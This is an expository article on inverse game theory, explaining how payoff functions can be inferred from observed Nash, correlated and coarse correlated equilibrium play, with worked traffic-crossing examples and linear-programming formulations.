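# Inverse game theory: recovering payoff functions from observed equilibrium play

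## Games, equilibria and the inverse question

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer what the players of a game want from how they play it. Game theorists usually start from the players' payoffs and derive the behaviour that should follow. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is observed and the payoffs are unknown. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) give the example of an experimenter who wants to know whether any payoffs would make her model consistent with what her subjects did.

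An observer can infer nothing about payoffs from behaviour without assuming some link between the two. Inverse game theory assumes that the players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Equilibrium has several precise definitions, and observers who use different ones can draw different conclusions from the same data.

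### Players, payoffs and regret

A game has a finite set of players, and each player $i$ has a finite set of actions $A_i$. A joint action $a$ lists one action for every player, and $a_{-i}$ is the same list without player $i$'s entry. The payoff function $u_i$ assigns a number $u_i(a)$ to each joint action, and higher numbers are better for player $i$. Many papers call this a "utility" function.

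Take two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment. Each can yield or go. In the table, driver 1's payoff comes first.

| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver most wants to go while the other yields, but if both go, they both get the worst outcome. Game theorists call this game "chicken", and Aumann (1987) used these same payoffs in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* to illustrate his own equilibrium concept.

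A mixed strategy for player $i$ is a probability distribution $p_i$ over that player's actions. A distribution $p$ over joint actions is more general, and assigns a probability $p(a)$ to each combination $a$ of the players' actions. It is the product of the mixed strategies if the players choose independently, but usually not if they respond to a common signal. For example, a traffic light that lets each of two drivers go half the time produces (go, yield) and (yield, go) with probability 1/2 each. Independent drivers cannot produce this distribution, because if each goes half the time, both go at once a quarter of the time.

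Equilibrium concerns what a player could gain by acting otherwise. A deviation is a rule $f$ by which player $i$ replaces its actions while the others keep theirs, and the regret attached to it at joint action $a$ is the gain the player missed by not applying it:

$$r_f(a) = u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a).$$

When both drivers yield, driver 1's regret for not having gone is 7 − 6 = 1. When driver 1 yields and driver 2 goes, that regret is 0 − 2 = −2, so yielding was better for driver 1. Averaging the regret over $p$ gives the expected regret. The players are in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with respect to a set of deviations if the largest expected regret over that set is at most $\varepsilon$, and in an exact equilibrium if it is zero or less.

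*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) distinguishes two families of deviation. A switch deviation replaces one particular action $x$ with another action $y$ and leaves everything else unchanged ("whenever I would have yielded, I go"). A fixed deviation always plays $y$. A player must see its own part of the joint action before it can switch, but it can commit to a fixed deviation before seeing anything.

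### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a product distribution $p$ from which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. For every player $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p_{-i}(a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ describes the play of the others. It is enough to check single actions, because the payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from the actions in it.

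At the crossing, (go, yield) is a Nash equilibrium because neither driver would gain by switching alone. Driver 1 would get 6 instead of 7 by yielding, and driver 2 would get 0 instead of 2 by going. By symmetry, (yield, go) is also a Nash equilibrium.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Suppose driver 2 yields with probability $q$. Driver 1 then expects $6q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 4q$ from yielding and $7q$ from going. These are equal when $q = 2/3$, which makes driver 1 indifferent between the two actions and any mixture of them. The same calculation holds for driver 2, so it is an equilibrium for both to yield with probability 2/3, and each driver's expected payoff is 14/3 (about 4.67). The obvious drawback is that both drivers go with probability 1/9.

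### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann's notion drops the requirement of independence. Imagine that a device draws a joint action from $p$ and shows each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is then best for everyone who expects the others to obey. For every player $i$ and every pair of actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

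In terms of regret, no switch deviation has positive expected regret. More complicated rules for replacing actions therefore cannot have positive expected regret either, because the expected regret of such a rule is the sum of the expected regrets of the switches that make it up.

Every joint action at the crossing except (go, go) has probability 1/3. A driver who sees "yield" knows the other driver is equally likely to have seen "yield" or "go". Obeying gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A driver who sees "go" knows the other will yield, so obeying gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

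Each driver must see only their own signal. A driver who saw "yield" and knew that the other had also seen "yield" would go, so the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. Because neither knows the other's signal, they can both yield a third of the time. As Aumann pointed out, this gives them payoffs that no lottery over Nash equilibria can reach. Their payoffs add up to 10, compared with 9 in either pure equilibrium and 9⅓ in the mixed one.

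| Equilibrium | (yield, yield) | (yield, go) | (go, yield) | (go, go) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 and 2 |
| Mixed Nash | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 14/3 each |
| Correlated | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 each |

Aumann proved that a correlated equilibrium can arise without a device to coordinate the players' actions. If all the players start from the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge among them that each maximizes its expected payoff given what it knows, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. On this reading, the probabilities in $p$ express the uncertainty of the other players, or of an outside observer, about what a player will do. This suits inverse game theory well, since its practitioner is an outside observer. But the result depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann found that very little is ruled out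 if each player may hold its own probabilities. In one of his examples, a two-player zero-sum game, both players can expect to win 3.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

The weakest of the three notions requires only that no player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action. For every player $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} p(a)\,u_i(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

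In the correlated equilibrium at the crossing, the other driver yields two thirds of the time. A driver who ignored the signals and always went would average 14/3, as would one who always yielded. Both averages are below the 5 that a driver gets by following the signals, so the distribution also passes this test.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can differ from a correlated one only if some player has at least three actions. At the crossing each driver has two, so a driver who commits to going departs from the signals only when the signal is "yield", which is the same deviation as switching from yield to go. Roth (2017) gives a three-action example in the lecture notes *NETS 412*. Two players each choose A, B or C. They get 1 each if both choose A or both choose B, −1 each if one chooses A and the other B, −1.1 each if both choose C, and 0 otherwise. Let the joint actions (A, A), (B, B) and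 (C, C) occur with probability 1/3 each. Following along is worth 0.3 on average. Committing to A or to B is worth 0, and committing to C is worse, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player who sees that its part is C should play A and get 0 instead of −1.1. A coarse correlated equilibrium can thus include foolish choices, as long as a player who commits to one action to avoid them would give up the good choices too.

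Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, any action $a_i$ that player $i$ uses with positive probability must be a best response to the others' strategies, since otherwise the player would gain by dropping it. Multiplying both sides of this best-response inequality by the action's probability $p_i(a_i)$ gives the correlated-equilibrium inequality, because under independence $p_i(a_i)\,p_{-i}(a_{-i}) = p(a_i, a_{-i})$. For unused actions, both sides are zero. In any correlated equilibrium, summing these inequalities over all of player $i$'s actions $a_i$, with $a_i'$ fixed, gives the coarse inequality, whose left side is the player's expected payoff and whose right side is what the player would get by committing to $a_i'$.

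Nash equilibrium requires the same inequality as coarse correlated equilibrium, but also requires that the players choose independently. If they do, Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium coincide, so an observer need not decide which one to assume.

When play is correlated, the observer must choose which equilibrium notion to assume. Assuming only coarse correlated equilibrium is safer in one respect. Roth notes that if every player follows a suitable learning rule, their record of play approaches such an equilibrium, however many players there are. But weak assumptions exclude few payoff functions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs coarse correlated equilibria in which the players use only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. An observer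 who assumes only the coarse inequality must therefore admit payoff functions under which every action the players took was a clear mistake.

### The inverse question

The inverse question, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers posed it, is which payoffs could have motivated the observed equilibrium behaviour. The inequalities are the same as before, but $p$ is now known and the payoffs $u_i(a)$ are unknown. A payoff function that satisfies the inequalities rationalizes the observed play, and the consistent set contains all such functions.

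Suppose an observer finds the three joint actions other than (go, go) each occurring a third of the time. The payoffs in the table at the start rationalize this as a correlated equilibrium. A payoff function equal to zero everywhere does too, since no driver can gain by deviating. So does the original table with 10 added to driver 1's payoff whenever driver 2 yields. Driver 1 cannot affect that bonus, so it cancels from every comparison between driver 1's actions. Piliouras and colleagues point out that no outside observer can tell two games apart when they differ only in this way. The observer therefore cannot narrow the set of consistent payoff functions to one without adding something to the data.

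The set of payoff functions that explain observed play can also be empty. The same observed distribution is not a product of independent strategies, so no payoff function, not even zero, makes it a Nash equilibrium. An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium must conclude that the model is wrong, but many payoff functions explain the distribution if the observer assumes correlated equilibrium instead.

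Papers differ in what they assume the observer knows. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suppose that the equilibrium distribution is known exactly. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) also assumes exactly observed mixed strategies, as a natural first step. In practice, an observer has a finite record of actions. For example, the record might cover nine crossings in which the drivers never both went. The correlated equilibrium above always produces such a record, but the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both go with probability 1/9, also produces one with probability $(8/9)^9$, or about 35 per cent. The record therefore does little to identify the distribution, and the observer would still have to infer the payoffs from that distribution.

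Papers also differ in their goals. One is to choose a single payoff function from the consistent set by some criterion. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, aim to estimate the entire set, so that the choice can wait until someone knows what the payoffs are for or has learned more about the game, such as that it is symmetric. Waugh and colleagues have a third goal, which is to predict play. Someone who knew the crossing payoffs perfectly would still not know which equilibrium the drivers will play. Predicting play well also does not require choosing between payoff functions that have the same equilibria.

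### Origins of the question

Economists have asked the inverse question about single consumers since Samuelson's work of 1938, under the heading of revealed preference. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the bundle bought. Afriat proved in 1967 that some increasing utility function explains a record of purchases exactly when the revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, and a linear program can check this. The zero-payoff problem arises here too, since a constant utility function explains any purchases, but requiring utility to be increasing excludes it. According to *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013), Sprumont was the first to extend the approach to noncooperative games, but he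 needed observations of play from every possible subset of the players' strategies, which is a demanding requirement.

Computer scientists came to the problem through inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to infer a reward function from the optimal behaviour of a single decision-maker, and characterized all the reward functions that would make that behaviour optimal. Such methods do not account for other players with their own motives. Waugh and colleagues, who first published their approach in 2011, addressed this by replacing individual optimality with regret, aiming to predict behaviour from few observations. Kuleshov and Schrijvers, whose work first appeared in 2015, sought to recover the payoffs themselves. They found that the inverse problem can be easier than the forward one. Computing a Nash equilibrium from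 known payoffs is intractable even with two players, but for a wide class of games of known structure, payoffs that rationalize a given equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

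## Finding payoffs by linear programming

Every equilibrium condition is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities. If the observer knows the distribution, the probabilities are fixed coefficients, so the conditions of all three equilibrium notions are linear in the unknown payoffs. The observer can therefore find payoffs by solving a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities and, optionally, maximize or minimize a linear objective. Standard algorithms do this in time polynomial in the size of the program.

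### Why the inverse problem is easier

For correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium, neither computing an equilibrium from payoffs nor recovering payoffs from an equilibrium is hard. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, writes both equilibrium conditions as linear systems with one unknown probability for each joint action, solvable in time polynomial in the number of joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers write the correlated-equilibrium condition as $p^\top C u_i \ge 0$, where the entries of the matrix $C$ are all 1, −1 or 0 and specify which payoffs to compare. They point out that the expression is linear in the probabilities $p$ when the payoffs $u_i$ are fixed, and in $u_i$ when $p$ is fixed.

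The symmetry does not hold for Nash equilibrium, because the players must also choose independently. Solving for the equilibrium then involves products of unknown probabilities. Neely (2013) notes in *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* that this makes the problem nonconvex, so the average of two solutions need not be a solution. At the crossing, (go, yield) and (yield, go) are both Nash equilibria, but averaging them gives the traffic light's distribution, which drivers choosing independently cannot produce.

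Computing a Nash equilibrium is in general PPAD-complete (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*). This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. With two players, the hard part is finding which actions each player uses. Once those are known, the remaining conditions are linear, but a player with 20 actions could be using any of more than a million sets of actions. An observer who knows the equilibrium distribution already knows which actions each player uses.

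If a distribution is an equilibrium of two games with the same actions, it is also an equilibrium of any game whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, calls this property consistency, and all three equilibrium notions have it because the two games give inequalities with the same coefficients, and a weighted average of those inequalities still holds. The set of payoffs consistent with the observed play is therefore convex even when the observer assumes Nash equilibrium, although the average of two Nash equilibria of a game need not be a Nash equilibrium.

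Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, find payoffs for an observed Nash equilibrium without a linear program. They choose payoffs to minimize the players' total regret against deviations chosen to maximize it, adjusting both in small gradient steps. In finite games, the number of steps needed to find payoffs that make the observed play an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The method also covers some games with a continuum of actions, where a finite list of inequalities is not enough.

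All of this requires knowing the distribution. If the payoffs and the distribution are both unknown, the constraints multiply them together, and Waugh and colleagues found that a direct formulation is then nonconvex. The average of two solutions may therefore not be a solution. For example, suppose driver 2 always yields and would not gain by going. Driver 1 always yielding is an equilibrium if driver 1 would lose 2 by going, and driver 1 always going is an equilibrium if driver 1 would gain 4. If we average both the payoffs and the behaviour, driver 1 would gain 1 by going but yields half the time, which is not an equilibrium.

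### The program for each equilibrium notion

In a two-player game, let player 1 have $m$ actions, and let $u(x,z)$ be player 1's payoff when it plays $x$ and player 2 plays $z$. These payoffs are unknown, but the observer knows every $p(x,z)$. Player 1's equilibrium conditions contain only player 1's payoffs, so the observer can solve for each player separately. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett, 2016) takes this approach.

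If the observer assumes correlated equilibrium, the program for player 1 is to find payoffs such that

$$\sum_{z} p(x,z)\,[u(x,z) - u(y,z)] \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for all actions } x \ne y.$$

There are $m$ choices of $x$ and $m-1$ choices of $y$ for each, which makes $m(m-1)$ inequalities. If the observer assumes coarse correlated equilibrium, the program is

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{z} p(x,z)\,[u(x,z) - u(y,z)] \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for all actions } y,$$

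which makes only $m$ inequalities. A player with ten actions has 90 correlated inequalities but 10 coarse ones.

Neely observes that the two counts agree only when every player has two actions, the case in which the two notions coincide.

An observer who assumes Nash equilibrium must first check that $p$ is the product of two mixed strategies $p_1$ and $p_2$. If it is, the $m$ coarse inequalities are enough, and they take a simpler form. Let

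$$w(x) = \sum_z p_2(z)\,u(x,z)$$

be what player 1 expects from action $x$. Since every action in use must be a best response, $w(x)$ has the same value for every action that player 1 uses, and is no greater for any action that it does not use. Barbara and colleagues characterize the Nash consistent set by these same equations and inequalities, though they state them for losses instead of payoffs.

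A game in Neely can serve as an example. Player 1 has three actions, player 2 has two, and there is a single Nash equilibrium. Player 1 never plays action 1, and plays actions 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Player 2 plays its two actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. After multiplying by 4, an observer who sees this play can conclude that

$$3u(2,1) + u(2,2) \;=\; 3u(3,1) + u(3,2) \;\ge\; 3u(1,1) + u(1,2).$$

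The payoffs Neely started from give 14, 14 and 11, but any six numbers that satisfy this equation and inequality would rationalize player 1's behaviour equally well.

The programs remain linear under some changes. An observer who expects the players to be only approximately in equilibrium can replace the zero on the right-hand side with $-\varepsilon$. If the observer believes that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, such as delay and risk of collision, the weights become the unknowns, and the inequalities are linear in them. With more than two players, $z$ stands for a combination of the others' actions, and the inequalities do not change. But the number of unknown payoffs grows exponentially with the number of players, so games with many players need a more compact description.

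### One driver at the crossing

Driver 1 has four unknown payoffs, but they enter the conditions only through two differences. Let $g$ be its gain from going when the other driver yields, and $h$ its gain from yielding when the other driver goes:

$$g = u(\text{go}, \text{yield}) - u(\text{yield}, \text{yield}), \qquad h = u(\text{yield}, \text{go}) - u(\text{go}, \text{go}).$$

The true values are $g = 7 - 6 = 1$ and $h = 2 - 0 = 2$. The program for correlated equilibrium has two inequalities. When the signal is "yield", driver 1 must not gain by going:

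$$-\,p(\text{yield}, \text{yield})\,g + p(\text{yield}, \text{go})\,h \;\ge\; 0.$$

When the signal is "go", it must not gain by yielding:

$$p(\text{go}, \text{yield})\,g - p(\text{go}, \text{go})\,h \;\ge\; 0.$$

The program for coarse correlated equilibrium has the same two inequalities because each driver has only two actions. The program for Nash equilibrium also has them, once the observer has checked that the drivers' actions are independent.

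Suppose first that the observer always sees (go, yield). Only $p(\text{go}, \text{yield})$ is positive, so the condition for "yield" reduces to 0 ≥ 0 and the condition for "go" reduces to $g \ge 0$, meaning that driver 1 does at least as well by going as by yielding when driver 2 yields. The observation does not restrict $h$, since driver 2 never goes. Driver 2's gain from yielding when driver 1 goes must also be at least zero.

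In the mixed equilibrium, the four joint actions have probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Multiplied by 9, the conditions are $-4g + 2h \ge 0$ and $2g - h \ge 0$, which together give $h = 2g$. In the correlated equilibrium that puts probability 1/3 on each joint action other than (go, go), the conditions are $h \ge g$ and $g \ge 0$.

| Observed play | Condition for "yield" | Condition for "go" | Result for driver 1 |
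|---|---|---|---|
| Always (go, yield) | none | $g \ge 0$ | $g \ge 0$, any $h$ |
| Mixed Nash | $h \ge 2g$ | $2g \ge h$ | $h = 2g$ |
| Correlated, 1/3 each | $h \ge g$ | $g \ge 0$ | $0 \le g \le h$ |

The mixed equilibrium determines the ratio of $h$ to $g$ exactly, but not their signs. The values $g = -1$ and $h = -2$ also satisfy $h = 2g$, but they describe a driver who wants to do whatever the other does. This driver is also indifferent when the other yields two thirds of the time. The correlated equilibrium rules this driver out but leaves the ratio open.

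Observations of this game can reveal at most the signs and the ratio, because multiplying $g$ and $h$ by the same positive number leaves both conditions unchanged. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues base one of their estimators on this fact. They describe the correlated equilibria of a game with two players and two actions each using one such ratio per player (1/2 for each driver here), then choose the payoffs and the equilibrium that together make the recorded actions most likely.

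They prefer this to a linear program because a program fed with recorded frequencies treats those frequencies as the equilibrium itself. Suppose the drivers follow the correlated equilibrium for nine crossings, and by chance both yield five times, while each of the other two permitted combinations occurs twice. The condition for "yield" becomes $2h \ge 5g$, or $g \le 0.4h$, which excludes the true payoffs, where $g = 0.5h$. In those nine crossings, driver 1 would have gained 1 five times and lost 2 twice by going whenever its signal was "yield", a net gain of 1/9 per crossing. An observer who allowed $\varepsilon = 1/9$ would have kept the true payoffs.

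### What coarse equilibrium admits

The following example shows how much the coarse program can differ from the correlated one. The row player has actions 1, 2 and 3, and the column player has actions 1 and 2. The observer sees (1, 1) with probability 0.45, (2, 2) with probability 0.45 and (3, 1) with probability 0.1. The column player's payoffs are constant, so any behaviour is optimal for it. The row player has the following payoffs.

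| Row player's payoff | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0 | 1 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0.5 | −1 |

Action 3 is strictly dominated, since action 1 does better against either column, yet the row player plays action 3 a tenth of the time. The row player's average payoff is 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95. The column player plays column 1 with probability 0.55, so committing to action 1 would give the row player 0.55, action 2 would give 0.45, and action 3 would give 0.275 − 0.45 = −0.175. All three are below 0.95, so the payoffs satisfy the coarse conditions.

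They fail the correlated ones. When the row player's part is 3, the column player always plays 1, and switching to action 1 would raise the row player's payoff from 0.5 to 1. The expected regret of this switch is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is positive.

With the payoffs as unknowns, the six correlated inequalities reduce to

$$u(1,1) = u(3,1) \ge u(2,1), \qquad u(2,2) \ge u(1,2), \qquad u(2,2) \ge u(3,2).$$

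The equality holds because the row player sometimes plays 1 and sometimes 3 when it can be sure that the column player plays 1, so neither can be better than the other. The coarse program has no such equality. Its condition against committing to action 1 is

$$0.1\,[u(1,1) - u(3,1)] \;\le\; 0.45\,[u(2,2) - u(1,2)].$$

The left side is what the row player loses by playing 3 when it should play 1, and the right side is what it would lose by playing 1 when it should play 2. If the other five payoffs stay as they are in the table, $u(3,1)$ could fall as low as −3.5 before the row player would do better to commit.

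An observer who assumes correlated equilibrium can conclude that no action the player took was strictly dominated by another. If $y$ gives more than $x$ whatever the others do, every term in the inequality for switching from $x$ to $y$ is negative or zero, and the sum is negative if the player ever uses $x$, which violates the inequality. Assuming only coarse correlated equilibrium supports a weaker conclusion. Brandl notes that a player who has an action that beats all its others in every situation must use it, so the observer can exclude payoffs under which an action the player never took is always the best.

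Correlated equilibrium is still not always the better assumption. It assumes that players use all the information in their own part of the joint action, and the conclusions depend on how finely the observer records those parts. In Brandl's example, the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's choice and 0 otherwise. The column player chooses each column half the time, and the row player always plays the top row. Both rows would earn 1/2 on average, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

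The top row could come in two versions with identical payoffs, one of which occurs only when the column player chooses the second column. A player told to play that version would know the column player's choice and should play the bottom row instead, so the distribution would no longer be a correlated equilibrium. It would still be a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who commits beforehand makes no use of the difference between versions. An observer who distinguishes drivers who creep forward from drivers who accelerate may therefore obtain a smaller consistent set under correlated equilibrium, even if the distinction doesn't affect anyone's payoff, but the set would not change under coarse equilibrium. If drivers don't connect how they themselves go with what the other driver will do, the observer is wrong to use the smaller set.

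### Trivial solutions and normalization

All-zero payoffs satisfy every inequality, as they did at the crossing. So does any other constant payoff function, because the inequalities depend only on differences between payoffs. Goktas and colleagues call such solutions spurious. Ziani and colleagues stress that these solutions are not a defect of any particular algorithm, because a method can avoid them only by discarding games that are consistent with the data or by using further information.

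A linear program for correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with no further conditions always has a solution, because all-zero payoffs satisfy its constraints. Finding a solution is therefore no evidence that the players were in equilibrium, and the solver may return only zeros. The payoffs also have no natural scale, because multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution.

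A normalization is an extra condition that fixes the scale, and a well-chosen one also excludes the trivial solutions. For driver 1, setting $h = 1$ makes the gain from avoiding a collision the unit of measurement. The true value of $g$ in these units is 1/2. Observing (go, yield) gives $g \ge 0$, observing the mixed equilibrium gives $g = 1/2$, and observing the correlated equilibrium gives $0 \le g \le 1$.

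This normalization also means that the program can have no solution. Suppose both drivers yield half the time and both go the other half. The conditions are then $g \le 0$ and $h \le 0$, which contradict $h = 1$. This contradiction depends on the assumption that driver 1 would rather yield than collide. Without an assumption about signs, any distribution in this game fits some payoffs with $g$ and $h$ not both zero, because each condition either restricts $(g, h)$ to one side of a line through the origin or does not restrict it, and two such half-planes always share points other than the origin.

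Other normalizations achieve less. Barbara and colleagues require every entry to lie between −1 and 1, which bounds the consistent set but still allows all-zero payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the numbers that describe a player's payoffs to sum to one. This excludes zero and fixes a scale, but it still allows constant payoffs. Driver 1's true payoffs of 6, 2, 7 and 0 are divided by their sum, 15, to give 6/15, 2/15, 7/15 and 0. Four payoffs of 1/4 also sum to one, and they make $g = h = 0$.

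Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that constant payoffs remain feasible in some games, and suggest requiring payoffs to be non-negative and choosing the solution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. This cannot solve the problem, because entropy among non-negative numbers that sum to one is greatest when they are all equal, so the objective selects constant payoffs wherever they are feasible.

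A more direct remedy is their non-indifference condition, which requires that in some situation the player can change its payoff by changing its own action. For driver 1, this means that $g$ and $h$ are not both zero. This condition is not linear, but because the scale is free, the observer can replace it with four linear programs that set $g = 1$, $g = -1$, $h = 1$ and $h = -1$ in turn. For the mixed equilibrium, all four have solutions. They return the true driver and the driver who wants to imitate the other, each at two different scales.

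Even this condition can be met by payoff differences in situations that never arose. If the observer always sees (go, yield), the values $g = 0$ and $h = 5$ satisfy it, although they make driver 1 indifferent in the only situation observed. The observer could instead require every action in use to be better than its alternatives by some fixed margin. For (go, yield), $g$ would then have to be at least the margin, which rules out indifference in the observed situation. But a player who mixes in a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it uses, so an observer who required a margin would reject every payoff function for the mixed equilibrium at the crossing, including the true one.

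## Games with many players

The linear program soon becomes too long to write down as players are added. If 20 players have two actions each, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ joint actions, and each player's payoff function needs a number for every one of them, as does the observed distribution. The program for correlated equilibrium still has only two inequalities per player, as at the crossing, but each now compares payoffs over the $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ combinations of the other players' actions. Every additional player doubles these figures, and with 30 players a single payoff function has more than a billion entries. Ziani and colleagues conclude in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* that the general problem is intractable with many players.

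Many games can be described far more compactly than by a full payoff table. A driver choosing a route, for example, may care how many others are on each road but not who they are. A game is succinct if a small number of parameters determines every payoff. Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed how to solve for those parameters without constructing the table.

### The algorithm for known structure

The first step is to list the outcomes that matter to player $i$. An outcome is something that a joint action either triggers or doesn't, such as "I go and both my neighbours yield". The player attaches a value $v_i(o)$ to each outcome $o$, and its payoff is the sum of the values of the outcomes triggered. In matrix form,

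$$u_i = O_i v_i,$$

where $O_i$ has a row for every joint action and a column for every outcome, with a 1 where the joint action triggers the outcome and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $O_i$ expresses the structure of the game, which the observer knows. Only the short vector $v_i$ is unknown.

The second step is to describe the equilibrium compactly, as a mixture of product distributions:

$$p(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \prod_j q_{kj}(a_j).$$

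A device could pick pattern $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$, after which each player $j$ would draw an action independently from $q_{kj}$. A Nash equilibrium needs only one pattern, and the traffic light at the crossing needs two. Every game has a correlated equilibrium with a short description of this kind, although the players may be following a different equilibrium that has no such description. A finite record of play always fits the form, because each recorded joint action is a pattern in which nobody randomizes. An observer who relies on the record would have to allow some regret $\varepsilon$, as with the record of nine crossings.

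The third step is to find how likely each outcome is. Let $P_k(o \mid x)$ be the probability of outcome $o$ if player $i$ plays $x$ and the others follow pattern $k$:

$$P_k(o \mid x) = \sum_{a_{-i}\,:\,(x,\,a_{-i})\text{ triggers }o}\;\; \prod_{j \ne i} q_{kj}(a_j).$$

This sum can have exponentially many terms. A game has the equilibrium summation property if some shortcut gives the answer in polynomial time.

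With these probabilities, the condition that player $i$ must not gain by switching from $x$ to $y$ becomes

$$\sum_{o} v_i(o) \left[\, \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, q_{ki}(x)\, \big( P_k(o \mid x) - P_k(o \mid y) \big) \right] \ge 0.$$

The observer can calculate everything in the square brackets, so this is a linear inequality in the short vector $v_i$. A player with $m$ actions and $d$ outcomes has $m(m-1)$ inequalities in $d$ unknowns, plus a normalization. If $d$ and $K$ grow only polynomially with the number of players, the program takes polynomial time to set up and solve. The paper's Lemma 4.2 mistakenly refers to the problem in which the structure is unknown, but its proof uses $O_i$ and so applies only when the observer knows $O_i$.

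### A ring of 20 drivers

Suppose 20 drivers wait at the 20 entries of a large roundabout, and each yields or goes. Each driver's payoff depends only on their own action and those of the drivers at the two neighbouring entries. These three actions have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so each driver has 8 unknown payoffs, instead of the $2^{20}$ (more than a million) there would be if payoffs depended on all 20 actions. The program therefore has $20 \times 8 = 160$ unknowns.

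We can test the program against payoffs built from the crossing game. Each driver plays the game with both neighbours and receives the sum of the two payoffs. If both neighbours yield, the driver gets 7 + 7 = 14 by going and 6 + 6 = 12 by yielding.

| What the neighbours do | Payoff from going | Payoff from yielding | Gain from going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| One yields, one goes | 7 | 8 | −1 |
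| Both go | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. If a driver goes, both neighbours yield with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The full sum runs over $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ combinations of what the other 17 drivers do, but the probabilities of these combinations add up to one and drop out. The equilibrium summation property requires this shortcut.

Write $D$ for the gain from going, with subscripts for the left and right neighbours' actions. The driver uses both actions, so it must be indifferent between them. After multiplying by 9, the two inequalities together give

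$$4D_{yy} + 2D_{yg} + 2D_{gy} + D_{gg} = 0.$$

The payoffs in the table satisfy this equation, since 8 − 2 − 2 − 4 = 0. The observer obtains one such equation for each driver without listing a million joint actions.

Suppose lights around the ring let the odd-numbered drivers go half the time and the even-numbered drivers go the other half. This equilibrium has two patterns. When a driver's signal is "go", both neighbours yield, so the inequality is $D_{yy} \ge 0$. When the signal is "yield", both neighbours go, so the inequality is $D_{gg} \le 0$. Each inequality involves only one pattern because the factor $q_{ki}(x)$ is zero in the other. If the observer averaged over the two patterns first, going would appear to change a driver's payoff by (2 − 4)/2 = −1, and the observer would wrongly reject the true payoffs. A player's own signal gives information about what the others are doing, so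 its probability must stay inside the sum over patterns.

### Graphical, polymatrix and congestion games

The ring is an example of a graphical game, in which a graph links the players and each payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of its neighbours. With $t$ actions per player and $k$ neighbours, there are $t^{k+1}$ combinations of these actions, or outcomes, however many players the game has. To find an outcome's probability, the observer multiplies the neighbours' probabilities, as in the ring. The method is practical only if each player has few neighbours. With ten neighbours and two actions per player, each player has 2,048 parameters.

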